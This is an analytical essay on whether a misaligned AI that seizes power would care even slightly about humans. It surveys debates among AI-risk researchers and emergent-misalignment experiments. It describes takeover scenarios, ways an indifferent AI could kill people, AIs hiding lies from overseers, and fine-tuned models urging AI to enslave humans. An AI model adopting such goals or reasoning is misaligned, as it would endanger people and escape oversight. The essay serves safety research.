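# Slight care for their creators in misaligned AIs

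## The question and how to break it into parts

In writing about AI risk, slight care is a small but nonzero weight that an AI's own goals give to what happens to its creators, the species that built it (humans, in our case). An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its developers intended. The idea of slight care applies to a takeover, in which one or more misaligned AIs become capable enough to take effectively all the power once held by the civilisation that built them. Some writers expect that even a misaligned AI would care about its creators a little, and that this would be enough to keep them alive. Others expect no such care, or expect it to take a form that the creators would not recognise as survival.

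In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, limits the scenario by excluding three kinds of case. In the first, some human group controls the AIs. In the second, the AIs buy their power from humans and largely honour the deal. In the third, digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power. In the remaining cases, humans cannot force the AIs to do anything, so their fate depends on what the AIs want and on what anyone outside might offer the AIs.

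### Why indifference would be enough to kill

Suppose first that the AI has no interest in its creators at all. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that such an AI would kill them anyway. He quotes MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, but they consist of "atoms which it can use for something else." Soares argues that burning plants and animals for energy would speed up the AI's thinking or its space probes, and that an earlier start would let the probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range.

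Earth's energy is trivial next to the Sun's, but Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take both, as long as harvesting the biosphere yields more energy than it uses. Taking the Sun's energy would be lethal on its own, because a Dyson sphere (a shell or swarm of collectors around a star) would leave Earth to freeze.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied under Soares's post that the by-products of very fast industrial growth are a nearer and much more important danger. Nearly all the energy that industry uses on Earth ends up as heat, and the planet can shed extra heat only by getting warmer. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly ten thousand times what humanity now uses. Releasing that much heat at the surface would raise the average temperature by tens of degrees, and an economy that doubled every year would grow by a factor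 of ten thousand in under fourteen years. Greenblatt lists boiling oceans among the possible outcomes, along with AIs stripping the biosphere for material, taking the Earth apart, or killing people who are mildly in the way, none of which requires a decision to exterminate anyone.

Soares gives two further reasons. A species that has just built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a real rival, so leaving the species free is risky. Having something to trade wouldn't protect humans either, because a capable enough AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the automobile arrived, and says the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

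How much would an AI have to care about its creators to spare them? Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) addresses half of this question. It argues against the claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would give up very little by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere wide enough to light the Earth. But he points out that a billionaire will give a stranger $77 only if he wants to, even though it is a tiny part of his fortune.

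The logic fits in one line. Let *c* be the share of its eventual resources that an AI gives up by sparing its creators, and let *w* be the largest share it would willingly give up for their sake. Leaving other motives aside, it spares them if

*w* > *c*.

An indifferent AI has *w* = 0, so it decides against its creators whenever *c* is above zero. But if *c* is tiny, as Greenblatt and Christiano both think, a *w* too small to show in anything else the AI does could be enough for it to decide in their favor. Christiano argued that when the AI has this little at stake, even tiny preferences outweigh the gain from a few more resources. He meant preferences in either direction, so a faint wish to be rid of humans would also be decisive. Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with this, because he says he is refuting only the appeal to the size of the solar system, and that the missing step is an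 AI that cares. The two camps can therefore accept the same inequality. They disagree about whether *w* is above zero and what exactly it would be a weight on.

### What slight care is, and what it is not

Christiano used "kindness" to mean respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, though he called it a poor name and only the best short one he had. For example, people care a little about satisfying the preferences of actual cows. They do not merely enjoy the look of cows, which some improved cow-shaped object might provide better. He suggested measuring kindness by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want or, if one pictures a mind as an economy of smaller agents, by the fraction of those smaller agents that are kind.

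Soares thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations, so he used "pseudokindness" instead. An AI is "pico-pseudokind" if it uses a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of existing weak agents, and "micro-pseudokind" if it uses a millionth. He also thought the idea was underdefined, because an AI could satisfy people's preferences in many ways that leave the people ruined.

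Slight care and pseudokindness overlap but are not the same. An AI might respect every weak agent it meets and have no special feeling for its makers, who would then benefit just as other weak agents, such as octopuses, would. Or it might care slightly about its makers in particular but not about their preferences, as a collector values a specimen. The second AI has slight care but may still do things to humans that they would dread.

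Slight care is also far from alignment, since an aligned AI would not have taken over against its developers' intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue against treating a slightly caring AI as a few per cent aligned in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice. They distinguish an AI that has picked up some fragments of human values from one that has the whole of human values at a low weight and acts on them once its stronger wants are satisfied. Only the low-weight version reliably gives humans a small pleasant future, and they think training would more plausibly produce fragments. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues that a somewhat humanlike AI would be somewhat safe. It has less force against Christiano, whose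 argument needs only one fragment, provided it is the right one.

Hostility is a separate question. Christiano was arguing against the claim that AIs would care so little about humans either way that they would use them for their atoms. He said explicitly that he was not discussing spite, or strong desires that human survival would frustrate.

Finally, an AI might spare its creators for gain. It could keep them, or scans of their brains, in the hope that aliens will one day pay for them. It could also take part in acausal trade, in which agents who can never interact cooperate by acting on predictions of what the other does. Greenblatt groups care and payment as sources of "small amounts of motivation", which makes sense if the only question is whether people live. But they fail for different reasons, since care can fade as an AI revises its own goals, while payment needs a buyer who wants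 these particular creatures alive.

### What might happen to the creators, and which of it is death

People use the same words to describe several different outcomes between a flourishing Earth and an empty one. In the table below, an upload is a digital copy of a person's mind.

| Fate | What becomes of the creators | Does Greenblatt count it as death? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth left intact | Industry spares the planet catastrophic damage and people go on living on its surface | No |
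| Humans in shelters | The oceans boil and the biosphere dies, while people live on in artificial habitats | No |
| Running uploads | The bodies are gone and digital copies of the minds run on computers | Yes, unless the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection |
| Stored scans never run | The data exist but no mind is active | He does not discuss it separately |
| Humans altered without consent | People continue in a changed form | Yes, if they would think the change about as bad as death, or if it turns them into extremely different people |
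| Nothing left | No bodies, no copies | Yes |

Each of the first three requires the AI to give up less than the one before, so a very weak motive might lead it to provide uploads and nothing better. Alteration has no fixed place in this order, because an AI could alter people in any setting.

Greenblatt makes consent the test of whether someone has died, so he can count one person as dead and another as alive even if their digital copies are identical. His example of a fatal alteration is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He describes uploading as digitizing *and* emulating a brain, so a stored scan that nobody ever runs would hardly count as survival. By extinction he means that every human is dead, in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. In a 2023 comment on Soares's post, he had used "kill" more narrowly, excluding cases where an AI preserves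 everyone's brains and revives the people later, or lets everyone live a normal lifespan but does not let civilisation continue afterwards. If a takeover caused humanity to live out its natural years and leave no descendants, that would probably count as extinction under his later definition, though not as killing under the earlier one.

Soares draws the line elsewhere. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he does not count it as survival if the AI builds an optimised facsimile of them. He also did not feel obliged to add a caveat about scans each time he said that everyone would die. He told Christiano that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and someone later ran a backup. Christiano answered that this matters only at the very lowest levels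 of care, since if the AI cared somewhat more, humans need not lose their bodies at all. Soares conceded that never mentioning the possibility of stored brains might mislead people, and considered adding footnotes.

So when one writer says that everyone dies and another says that most people live, they may be imagining the same event. For this estimate, a creator is spared if they are left alive in a form they would accept as survival. This definition follows Greenblatt in letting the people concerned decide, so an upload can count as survival for one person and death for another.

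### How the dispute ran

Most of the argument took place in forum posts and their comments. In 2022 Soares argued that decision theory would not make AIs keep humans alive, and that hopes that it would actually depend on the charity of distant aliens. In 2023 he published *But why would the AI kill us?* and a companion post, which argued that AIs would not come to share humanity's broad concern for other minds by default. Christiano answered both at length, and in the replies to the companion post he and Soares settled on the terms "kindness" and "pseudokindness". Yudkowsky's post about sunlight followed in September 2024, and within days another forum user had reposted the older exchange because it still felt unresolved. The book appeared in September 2025. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives its thesis as the claim that losing control is the default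 outcome of building superhuman AI. People who share much of Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm criticized the title. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research recommended the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), but doubted in a footnote that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. Greenblatt published his notes the same month. Raemon defended the book in *The title is reasonable* (2025), and in the comments the AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that it was "extremely not obvious" that most of the minds we might build would not care about humans. Raemon replied that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that premise rather than simply assume it. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they never meant the title as complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "you'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

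### The five questions

An estimate of whether the creators are spared has to answer these in order:

1. Does any care for the creators arise in the AI, and does it last as the AI rethinks its goals?
2. If so, does it protect the actual creators as they are, or does it attach to something that merely resembles them?
3. If it does protect them, is it strong enough to cover the cost?
4. If the AI's own care falls short, would outside payment or plain self-interest do the job?
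5. Even with a sufficient motive in place, what could kill the creators anyway?

The last question is there because a takeover can be violent. Shlegeris points out that an AI barely able to win might have to kill people it would rather leave alone.

Write *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the chances of a favourable answer to the first three questions, each assuming that the ones before it went well. Their product, *s* = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃, is the chance that the AI's own care is enough. Let *d* be the chance that some other motive suffices when care does not, and *k* the chance that the creators die despite a sufficient motive. Then

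P(spared) = [*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*] × (1 − *k*).

Under the formula, the creators die if the AI has no motive to keep them alive. This is slightly too pessimistic, since an AI might not want rapid industrial growth, though Greenblatt doubts that this would change much. A more difficult problem is that the terms depend on each other. He thinks a very weak motive would do little to reduce deaths in the takeover itself, while a strong one could greatly reduce them, so *k* depends on how much the AI cares as well as on whether it cares enough to provide shelters.

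Whose values fill the universe is a separate question, which good answers to the first five do not settle. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humanity survives, perhaps very comfortably, because AIs slightly endorse its welfare, but receives only a tiny part of the resources it might have had. Yudkowsky and Soares would still consider this a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people the AIs kept alive were happy. One commenter under Soares's 2023 post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families are killed than about who gets the galaxies. Soares replied that many people do say this, but guessed that on reflection they would find they had been mistaken.

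## Would any care for the creators arise?

Christiano made the fullest case for expecting some care in a 2023 argument with Soares. He was disputing how confident Soares and Yudkowsky were that there would be none or almost none. As he read them, they saw about a 90 per cent chance that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want, and perhaps the same chance that it would give nothing at all. Soares replied that he hadn't really tried to put a number on it and wasn't sure he would go above 90 per cent. A trillionth is a very small share, which Christiano, writing under *But why would the AI kill us?*, put at $100 a year for the whole of humanity.

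### The argument from human kindness

Christiano argues from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He thinks humans use well over a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. He estimates that a millionth is about $100 million a year, and the largest conservation charities each spend several times that. He also thinks people would use more than a trillionth of their resources to treat fictional characters well or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. By his estimate, humans exceed a trillionth by a factor of a million, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would use less than a trillionth.

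Why think the human case is typical? Christiano expects minds that come out of selection or training to have a messy collection of preferences rather than one clean goal, and every separate preference is another chance for a kind one. Suppose a mind has *N* independent preferences of equal weight, each with a chance *q* of being kind. The chance that at least one of them is kind is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

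If *q* is one in a thousand, a mind with a single preference is almost certainly unkind, but a mind with a thousand preferences has a 63 per cent chance of having at least one kind preference. A single kind preference would carry a thousandth of the total weight, a billion times more than a trillionth.

The formula depends heavily on the preferences being independent, as Christiano recognises. A thousand preferences that all grew from the same two or three sources give only two or three independent chances. Humanity has many such chances because eight billion people differ in temperament and upbringing, and a minority who care about whales can be enough to get whales protected. An AI may lack this advantage, since millions of copies of one model would be closer to a single chance.

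In a 2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether AIs will have many diverse drives at all. An AI might end up caring only about some strange correlate of the reward it received in training. He directs this at Yudkowsky and Soares, who also rely on the premise of diverse drives. They argue in their book that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. But a huge mix also gives kindness many chances to appear, so their case for expecting an insatiable desire and no kindness depends on kind preferences being far rarer than insatiable ones. They do hold this, and it isn't absurd, since a great many desires are open-ended and few concern the wishes of other creatures.

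Christiano's last step is to argue that selection would have little effect on so small a weight. In population genetics, a trait that cuts reproduction by a fraction *s* takes on the order of 1/*s* generations to become noticeably rarer, which is a trillion generations if *s* is a trillionth. This estimate would be too optimistic if the losses came all at once, because an AI that held back for its creators' sake during a fight with rival AIs might lose far more than a trillionth. A patient AI could avoid this by acquiring resources as fast as its rivals and acting on its care afterwards, though its creators might not live that long.

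Weak selection against a trait leaves its emergence to accidents of how a mind forms, rather than favoring it. These accidents include inductive biases, the tendencies of a learning process to settle on some solutions rather than others. Nobody understands them well enough to predict a trace of kindness or, Christiano argues, to rule one out.

### Are humans really an example?

People kill tens of billions of animals a year for food, so the claim that humans are kind to weaker species needs defending. Christiano argues that people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them get something else they want, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily insignificant reason. Factory farming shows that people put a low weight on animals compared with cheap meat, but it doesn't show that the weight is zero, which his opponents need to establish.

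Soares is more pessimistic about livestock and thinks cow numbers might collapse, as horse numbers did, if people learned to grow good meat in laboratories. The survival of cows is therefore poor evidence of care, because their usefulness also protects them. Wild species with no economic value are a better test. People go to some trouble to save endangered species, though they do very little for individual animals, and they have wiped out many other species by clearing their habitat, usually without wishing them harm. This supports Christiano's claim that some care exists, but it also shows that creatures can easily die even when somebody cares about them slightly.

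Soares made a more basic objection, that humans themselves don't have this kind of care in the sense that matters. He might spend five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same five dollars could set the fish on a path towards learning the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would likewise teach it friendship rather than grant its wishes. An agent can withhold even a millionth of its resources from something if a slightly different use of them looks better. Christiano answered that ordinary people who saw that a creature hated their help would try some other way of helping. Most of this dispute is about what a caring agent would try to achieve. Soares concedes much of the question of whether the care exists, because someone who wants fish to learn friendship is not indifferent to fish.

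One objection is that humans may look for kindness in AIs only because they happen to be kind themselves, like a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano agrees that it would be a mistake to reason that humans like art, so AIs will too. He argues that kindness is different because any species about to build a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will be kind to it, whatever the species itself is like. That seems right for the general question of whether an AI would care about weaker agents, but the reply is less convincing for more specific kinds of care. Soares could see it working for an AI that grants every wish within a budget, but was much more sceptical about an AI that does right by people in a way they would find reasonable, since that describes a specifically human way of caring.

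### What one example can show

Another objection is that kindness is one of countless possible goals, no more special than filling space with squiggles, so far fewer than one mind in a trillion would have it. Christiano replies that the human example would then be a miracle. Observing a single kind mind multiplies the odds that half of minds are kind, rather than a trillionth, by half a trillion. One example barely helps distinguish 20 per cent from 80 per cent, but it is strong evidence against one in a trillion.

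The calculation assumes that humans and AIs are draws from the same pool, and here Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. Let *a* be the chance that whatever made humans kind, or something that does the same job, also operates in AIs. Let *h* be the chance of care if it does and *b* the chance if it doesn't. Then

P(care) = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

If *h* is one half and *b* is zero, the result is 10 per cent when *a* is one in five, and 0.1 per cent when *a* is one in five hundred. Soares once restated Christiano's position in similar terms, saying that the estimate starts at around 50 per cent and the peculiarities of human history could lower it to perhaps 10, but not to 0.1, especially for preferences this weak. Christiano's own version, under *But why would the AI kill us?*, was more optimistic. He could see getting down to 50 per cent, but not to 10.

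### Where human kindness came from

The value of *a* depends on what made humans kind. Yudkowsky and Soares give their account in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the online supplement to their book. Early hominids had to predict friends and enemies, and because their brains were alike, the easiest way was for each to use its own brain as a model of the others'. They came to feel some of the feelings they were modelling, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Hominids were also bad at working out exactly who was related to whom, so their fondness for family spread to anyone nearby. Aliens who were better at arithmetic before they began living in large groups might have felt a quarter as much loyalty to a cousin as to a sibling, and never developed goodwill towards outsiders.

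Culture as well as biology shaped human kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares think slavery mostly ended with the help of a specific religious belief, that God made all people and holds them equal. Because human kindness depended on so many accidents, they would be sad but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders. They put the chance for AIs much lower. Soares had earlier argued in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that niceness helped our ancestors mainly because it won them allies, and that other traits, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read, can win allies too.

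Christiano didn't dispute that kindness may have begun as a misfire of care for kin, but he pointed out that the pressures in AI training could misfire in a similar way, since developers reward AIs for doing what people like and for appearing kind. Yudkowsky compares the result he expects to humans' love of ice cream. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants love ice cream even though those ancestors never encountered it. An AI rewarded for kindness might likewise come to love something far removed from kindness. Christiano thought this inconsistent, because human niceness has survived far outside the conditions that produced it, and under what look like weaker pressures than those on AIs.

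A related objection is that humans care about strangers because the genome is too small to specify a brain in detail, so care for kin spilled over to everyone else. But people can tell relatives from strangers and still care a little about strangers. Machine learning also uses crude shortcuts, and Christiano had never seen a persuasive argument that the genome's shortcuts lead to kindness while machine learning's don't.

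He also used Yudkowsky's list of accidents as evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If ten separate things made humans kinder, he argued, other species will have their own assortment of such things, and with this many causes the results tend to average out. It would be more plausible that humans are extreme if their kindness had a single lucky cause.

The arithmetic supports him if the causes add up. Suppose there are ten possible causes, and each has a one-half chance of being present in a given species and adds one unit of kindness if it is. The average species gets five units, about nine in ten get between three and seven, and only one in 1,024 gets none. With just one possible cause, half of all species would get none. The variance of the total rises as causes are added, but the spread relative to the average falls with the square root of their number, and the relative spread matters for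 whether a species ends up with nothing.

If kindness instead requires all ten causes, the same numbers leave only one species in 1,024 with any kindness at all. The story about slavery seems to fit this model, since Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that universal moral concern would have arisen without the religious step. But universal concern is a much higher bar than a trillionth. Wincing at someone else's pain might be enough for a trace of care, without any theology, so adding up the causes seems the better model for evolved species.

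Christiano's argument from averaging across species applies poorly to AIs. The items on Yudkowsky's list all belong to social animals with evolved brains, so an AI could lack every one of them at once, and averaging across species gives no protection against that. The argument therefore makes kind aliens more likely but does little to make kind AIs more likely. At least one reader of the exchange reacted this way, raising their estimate for aliens above 5 per cent while still expecting no kindness from AIs. Christiano has to offer separate causes of kindness in AIs, and the ones he offers all come from training.

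### The objection Christiano found strongest

One argument for Yudkowsky's view did impress him. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid. Liking its neighbours helps a creature that can't work out when a favour will be returned. A creature clever enough to work this out no longer needs the liking, which becomes a disadvantage whenever it would gain from betrayal. If evolution had kept optimising humans long after they became clever, it might have removed the liking. AI developers do keep training their systems as they become clever, so training might remove any similar liking in AIs.

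Christiano thinks the argument works only if kindness is a disadvantage on the tasks used in training. An assistant that earns its reward by helping people loses no reward by liking them. But kindness reduces the reward of an AI trained to outwit rivals in a negotiation, or to finish a long project whatever stands in its way, and Christiano accepts that enough training of this sort would eventually remove it. The argument is strongest against care that is strong enough to change what the AI does in training. A weight of a trillionth would hardly ever change an action, so training would put almost no direct pressure on the AI to lose it. But nothing in training would preserve it either, and it could vanish as a side effect of larger changes.

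### Three kinds of training

Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of human text. Even Steven Byrnes, who works on the dangers of AI that learns the way brains do, doesn't expect this stage to produce a ruthless system. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he reasons that the people such a model imitates are not ruthless. Carlsmith adds that evolution couldn't have given humans the goal of spreading their genes as such, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, learns what honesty and harmlessness mean early in its development, so these concepts are available when its motives take shape.

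An AI can know a concept without caring about it, as Carlsmith acknowledges. By "human-like" motives he means motives built from human concepts, so an AI obsessed with paperclips would qualify as long as it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that picking up preferences from the ideas around you is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. They add that an AI with the same habit would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards the things people speak well of. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, which an AI that imitates it well would learn.

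Soares's argument about empathy is weaker for language models than for other AIs. He expects an AI to represent people in a very different format from the one it uses for itself, so imagining someone's pain wouldn't cause anything like pain in the AI. But a language model uses the same network to write its own replies and to predict what people write. Its representations of itself and of people may therefore overlap more than he expects, although overlap alone wouldn't amount to concern for people.

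After this first stage, developers reward the model for answers that people judge helpful and decent. Carlsmith is struck by how well fairly basic methods of this kind have worked, and by how often the good behaviour carries over to situations somewhat unlike the training. He complains that people who worry about alignment count an AI's bad behaviour as evidence and ignore its good behaviour. But developers are rewarding conduct, which need not come from care. Soares imagines an AI whose niceness operates only when there is a smiling human in front of its camera. Byrnes thinks a strong optimiser would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Experiments on current models can narrow down which of these is happening, but there is no evidence yet from an AI that could seize power.

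Training might also give an AI a motive other than care that has a similar effect. Carlsmith puts much of his hope for safety in motives that rule out certain kinds of action, such as lying, regardless of the results. If an AI has taken over, any such motive against seizing power must have failed. A separate aversion to killing people might still be intact, and it could be enough to protect them if sparing them takes few resources. Carlsmith describes the standard worry that a capable agent will look for actions that such motives don't rule out. For example, an AI that would never kill anyone directly might still let its factories overheat the planet.

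The last kind of training is reinforcement learning on tasks, in which the system tries things out and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Byrnes builds his case on this kind of training. An AI that could run companies it founded for years, or invent new sciences, couldn't do so by choosing actions at random, and he sees only two other explanations: it imitates people who have the skill, or it searches for actions that bring about the outcome it wants. He thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond its human data, while search can, and that a system searching for the best way to reach a goal is ruthless unless somebody has made it otherwise. He thinks this applies whether superintelligence comes from language models or from some new design, because either would have to rely on search. In June 2026 he restated the view in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment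 debate*, writing that careful thought about superintelligence gives good reasons to expect scheming and ruthlessness, barring a breakthrough in alignment.

Humans are an obvious counterexample, since Byrnes agrees that human brains run on reinforcement learning and planning and that most people are not ruthless. He credits the social instincts that evolution gave them, and says nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent. One commenter asked whether an AI could learn the human way of pursuing goals, including the social instincts, by imitating people working on long projects. Byrnes doubted it, because he thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning in between in a way that would carry over to a new subject.

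To show what he thinks is missing, he imagines millions of language models shut in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. For them to develop new sciences, something in the box must sort good ideas from bad by their results, and that process would gradually dilute whatever the models had absorbed from human text. This is a serious worry about the long run, but it is less decisive for the moment of takeover. The first AI able to seize power may have been through fairly little of this process, and an AI that cared about anything would have a reason to protect that care from dilution.

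Byrnes's argument also proves less about slight care than his title suggests. Ruthlessness is a way of pursuing goals, and those goals could still include people. One of his own examples is an AI that starts from the idea that human happiness is good and ends up forcibly drugging everyone. Such an AI gives people far more than a trillionth of its attention, and it harms them because it cares about the wrong thing. Real indifference requires the further assumption that the AI has no goals concerning people. That is quite plausible if nearly all of its abilities come from rewards for money earned or tests passed, but less so if developers add such rewards to a model that began with human text and went through years of correction by people.

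### Whether care survives reflection

Any care that training produces would still have to survive the AI's examination of its own goals. Soares thinks it probably wouldn't. He describes an AI that behaves nicely when it thinks about particular people but reaches harsher conclusions when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. If it noticed the conflict, it might decide that the game theory is correct and replace its niceness with tools that do the same job. In the supplement, he and Yudkowsky say that if an AI had a stray preference for free people getting what they want, they mostly wouldn't expect that preference to survive this process.

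One reply is that the AI itself does the reflecting, so if it starts with some kindness, it has a reason to avoid changes it would find horrifying. Soares's own example can also be read against him. He describes a person who enjoys sneering at outsiders but has a faint doubt about it, and who gives it up after some reflection. A small decent impulse overcomes a much stronger one. The example supports his claim that the result of reflection is very sensitive to details, but that sensitivity could enlarge a trace of care as well as erase it. This is a good reason to be unsure whether the AI would end up caring about its creators, but a weaker reason to expect that it wouldn't care at all.

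### Do creators have a special claim?

Christiano thinks an AI might also care about humans for more particular reasons than that they are weak agents who happen to be around. Humans created it, it has interacted with them, and they seemed like important actors in the world it learned about. Its training text is mostly by and about people, so if training leaves stray preferences, more of them will probably concern humans than octopuses. But humans' prominence only makes them a likely subject of such preferences, and the AI could end up disliking them.

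The human precedent is less helpful here than it is for general kindness, because people have no makers apart from their parents. The nearest parallel may be their gods. Christiano counts respect for gods among the things people will make small sacrifices for, even if they don't believe in them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, used gods to make the opposite point. He still finds the ancient gods interesting, but he no longer cares about them the way he cares about people, because the idea of a god stopped making sense to him as he learned more. He expects "weak agents" and "preferences" to stop making sense to a mind that understands far more than humans do. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI could check that its creators exist.

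If an AI cared about weaker creatures in general, its creators would have to share that care with other animals. Christiano notes that cows get only a small part of what humans spend on weaker creatures, and an AI that counted all animals equally might spend nearly everything on nematodes (tiny worms), the most numerous of them. A special attachment to its creators would avoid this dilution but has no precedent. General care and special attachment could arise separately, so the chance of at least one is higher than the chance of either alone.

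### Setting the probability

Counting possible goals doesn't show how likely an AI is to care for its creators unless we also know how likely training is to produce each goal. Many people settle the question by counting anyway. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into their steps, traces one case for extinction through 12 speakers. One step in that case is that "the majority of possible goal structures have no place for humans." This may well be true as a count, but most printed pages are readable even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. The orthogonality thesis, to which Soares refers his readers, doesn't give a probability either. It holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, which is a claim about what could exist. Byrnes, though a pessimist, also objects to treating minds as random draws. When the optimist in his dialogue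 talks of picking a random mind, he answers that minds don't appear out of nowhere, and he bases his own forecast on particular learning methods. Optimists can make the same mistake by thinking of one way an AI might come to care and treating it as the expected result.

A better method is to estimate the probability of each way care could arise, and then the probability that something defeats them all. Suppose, for illustration, that imitating human text has a 30 per cent chance of leaving a trace of care, that reward for kind behaviour has a 20 per cent chance, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of care turning up by accident among an AI's many preferences. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 50 per cent. If there is also a one in three chance that later training or reflection removes every trace, the chance that any care remains falls to about 33 per cent.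 With the same starting figures, someone would need to be 98 per cent confident that every trace is removed to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

Byrnes's account of reinforcement learning is the argument most likely to rule out every route to care at once. A reader who finds it convincing could reasonably put the chance of any lasting care at 5 or 10 per cent, while one who expects the first dangerous AIs to keep much of what they took from human text might put it at 50 per cent or more. Figures near zero require more confidence about the minds of future AIs than either side has shown. During his exchange with Christiano, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them into something it preferred, because preferences about existing agents might be common enough to pass a threshold of one in a thousand.

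## What experiments on today's models show

Slight care is too weak for ordinary tests to detect, but experiments on existing models can still test parts of the argument about whether it arises. Researchers have made well-behaved models misaligned to see how they talk about people, and have had models choose between human lives. Others have studied where models' values come from.

### What happens when a model goes wrong

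In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the new version sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20 per cent on eight questions Betley's team had selected and 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed beforehand.

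Betley's team also presented the same insecure code as material for a security course and fine-tuned the model on that instead. Most of the misalignment disappeared. The code hardly differed, so the model must have picked up on the apparent intent behind it. Nadaf didn't see this contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version. The effect of intent may therefore depend on the model's size.

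*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports similar results from training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice or secure code did not have this effect. The paper counts an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes something illegal or unethical. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control.

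The damage varies a lot between models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the coding experiment on two OpenAI models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Another model rated the alignment of their answers to Betley's eight questions from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
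| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

These are average scores, not shares of bad answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the share of bad answers ranged from about 17 to 35 per cent across four models and three sets of bad data. Much higher figures depend on how researchers count. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) put 350 questions to six spoiled versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, ten times each, and found rates from 65 to 97 per cent when they counted only the most harmful answer to each question. A model that answers harmfully one time in ten, with each attempt independent, would reach 65 per cent on this measure.

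The effect is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that whether a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once depended largely on the length of the responses.

### Hostile character or partial shift?

Perhaps bad training makes the model adopt a hostile character in full. That would be bad for the creators even if sparing them required giving up almost nothing, because, as Christiano noted, a faint dislike of humans could then decide the outcome as easily as a faint liking. Or perhaps training changes some of the model's tendencies and leaves others in place, possibly including concern for people.

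Wang and colleagues have the best evidence for a hostile character. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features, to find what had changed in the misaligned models. The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers amplified it in an ordinary GPT-4o, the model answered like a cartoon villain. Turning it down in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

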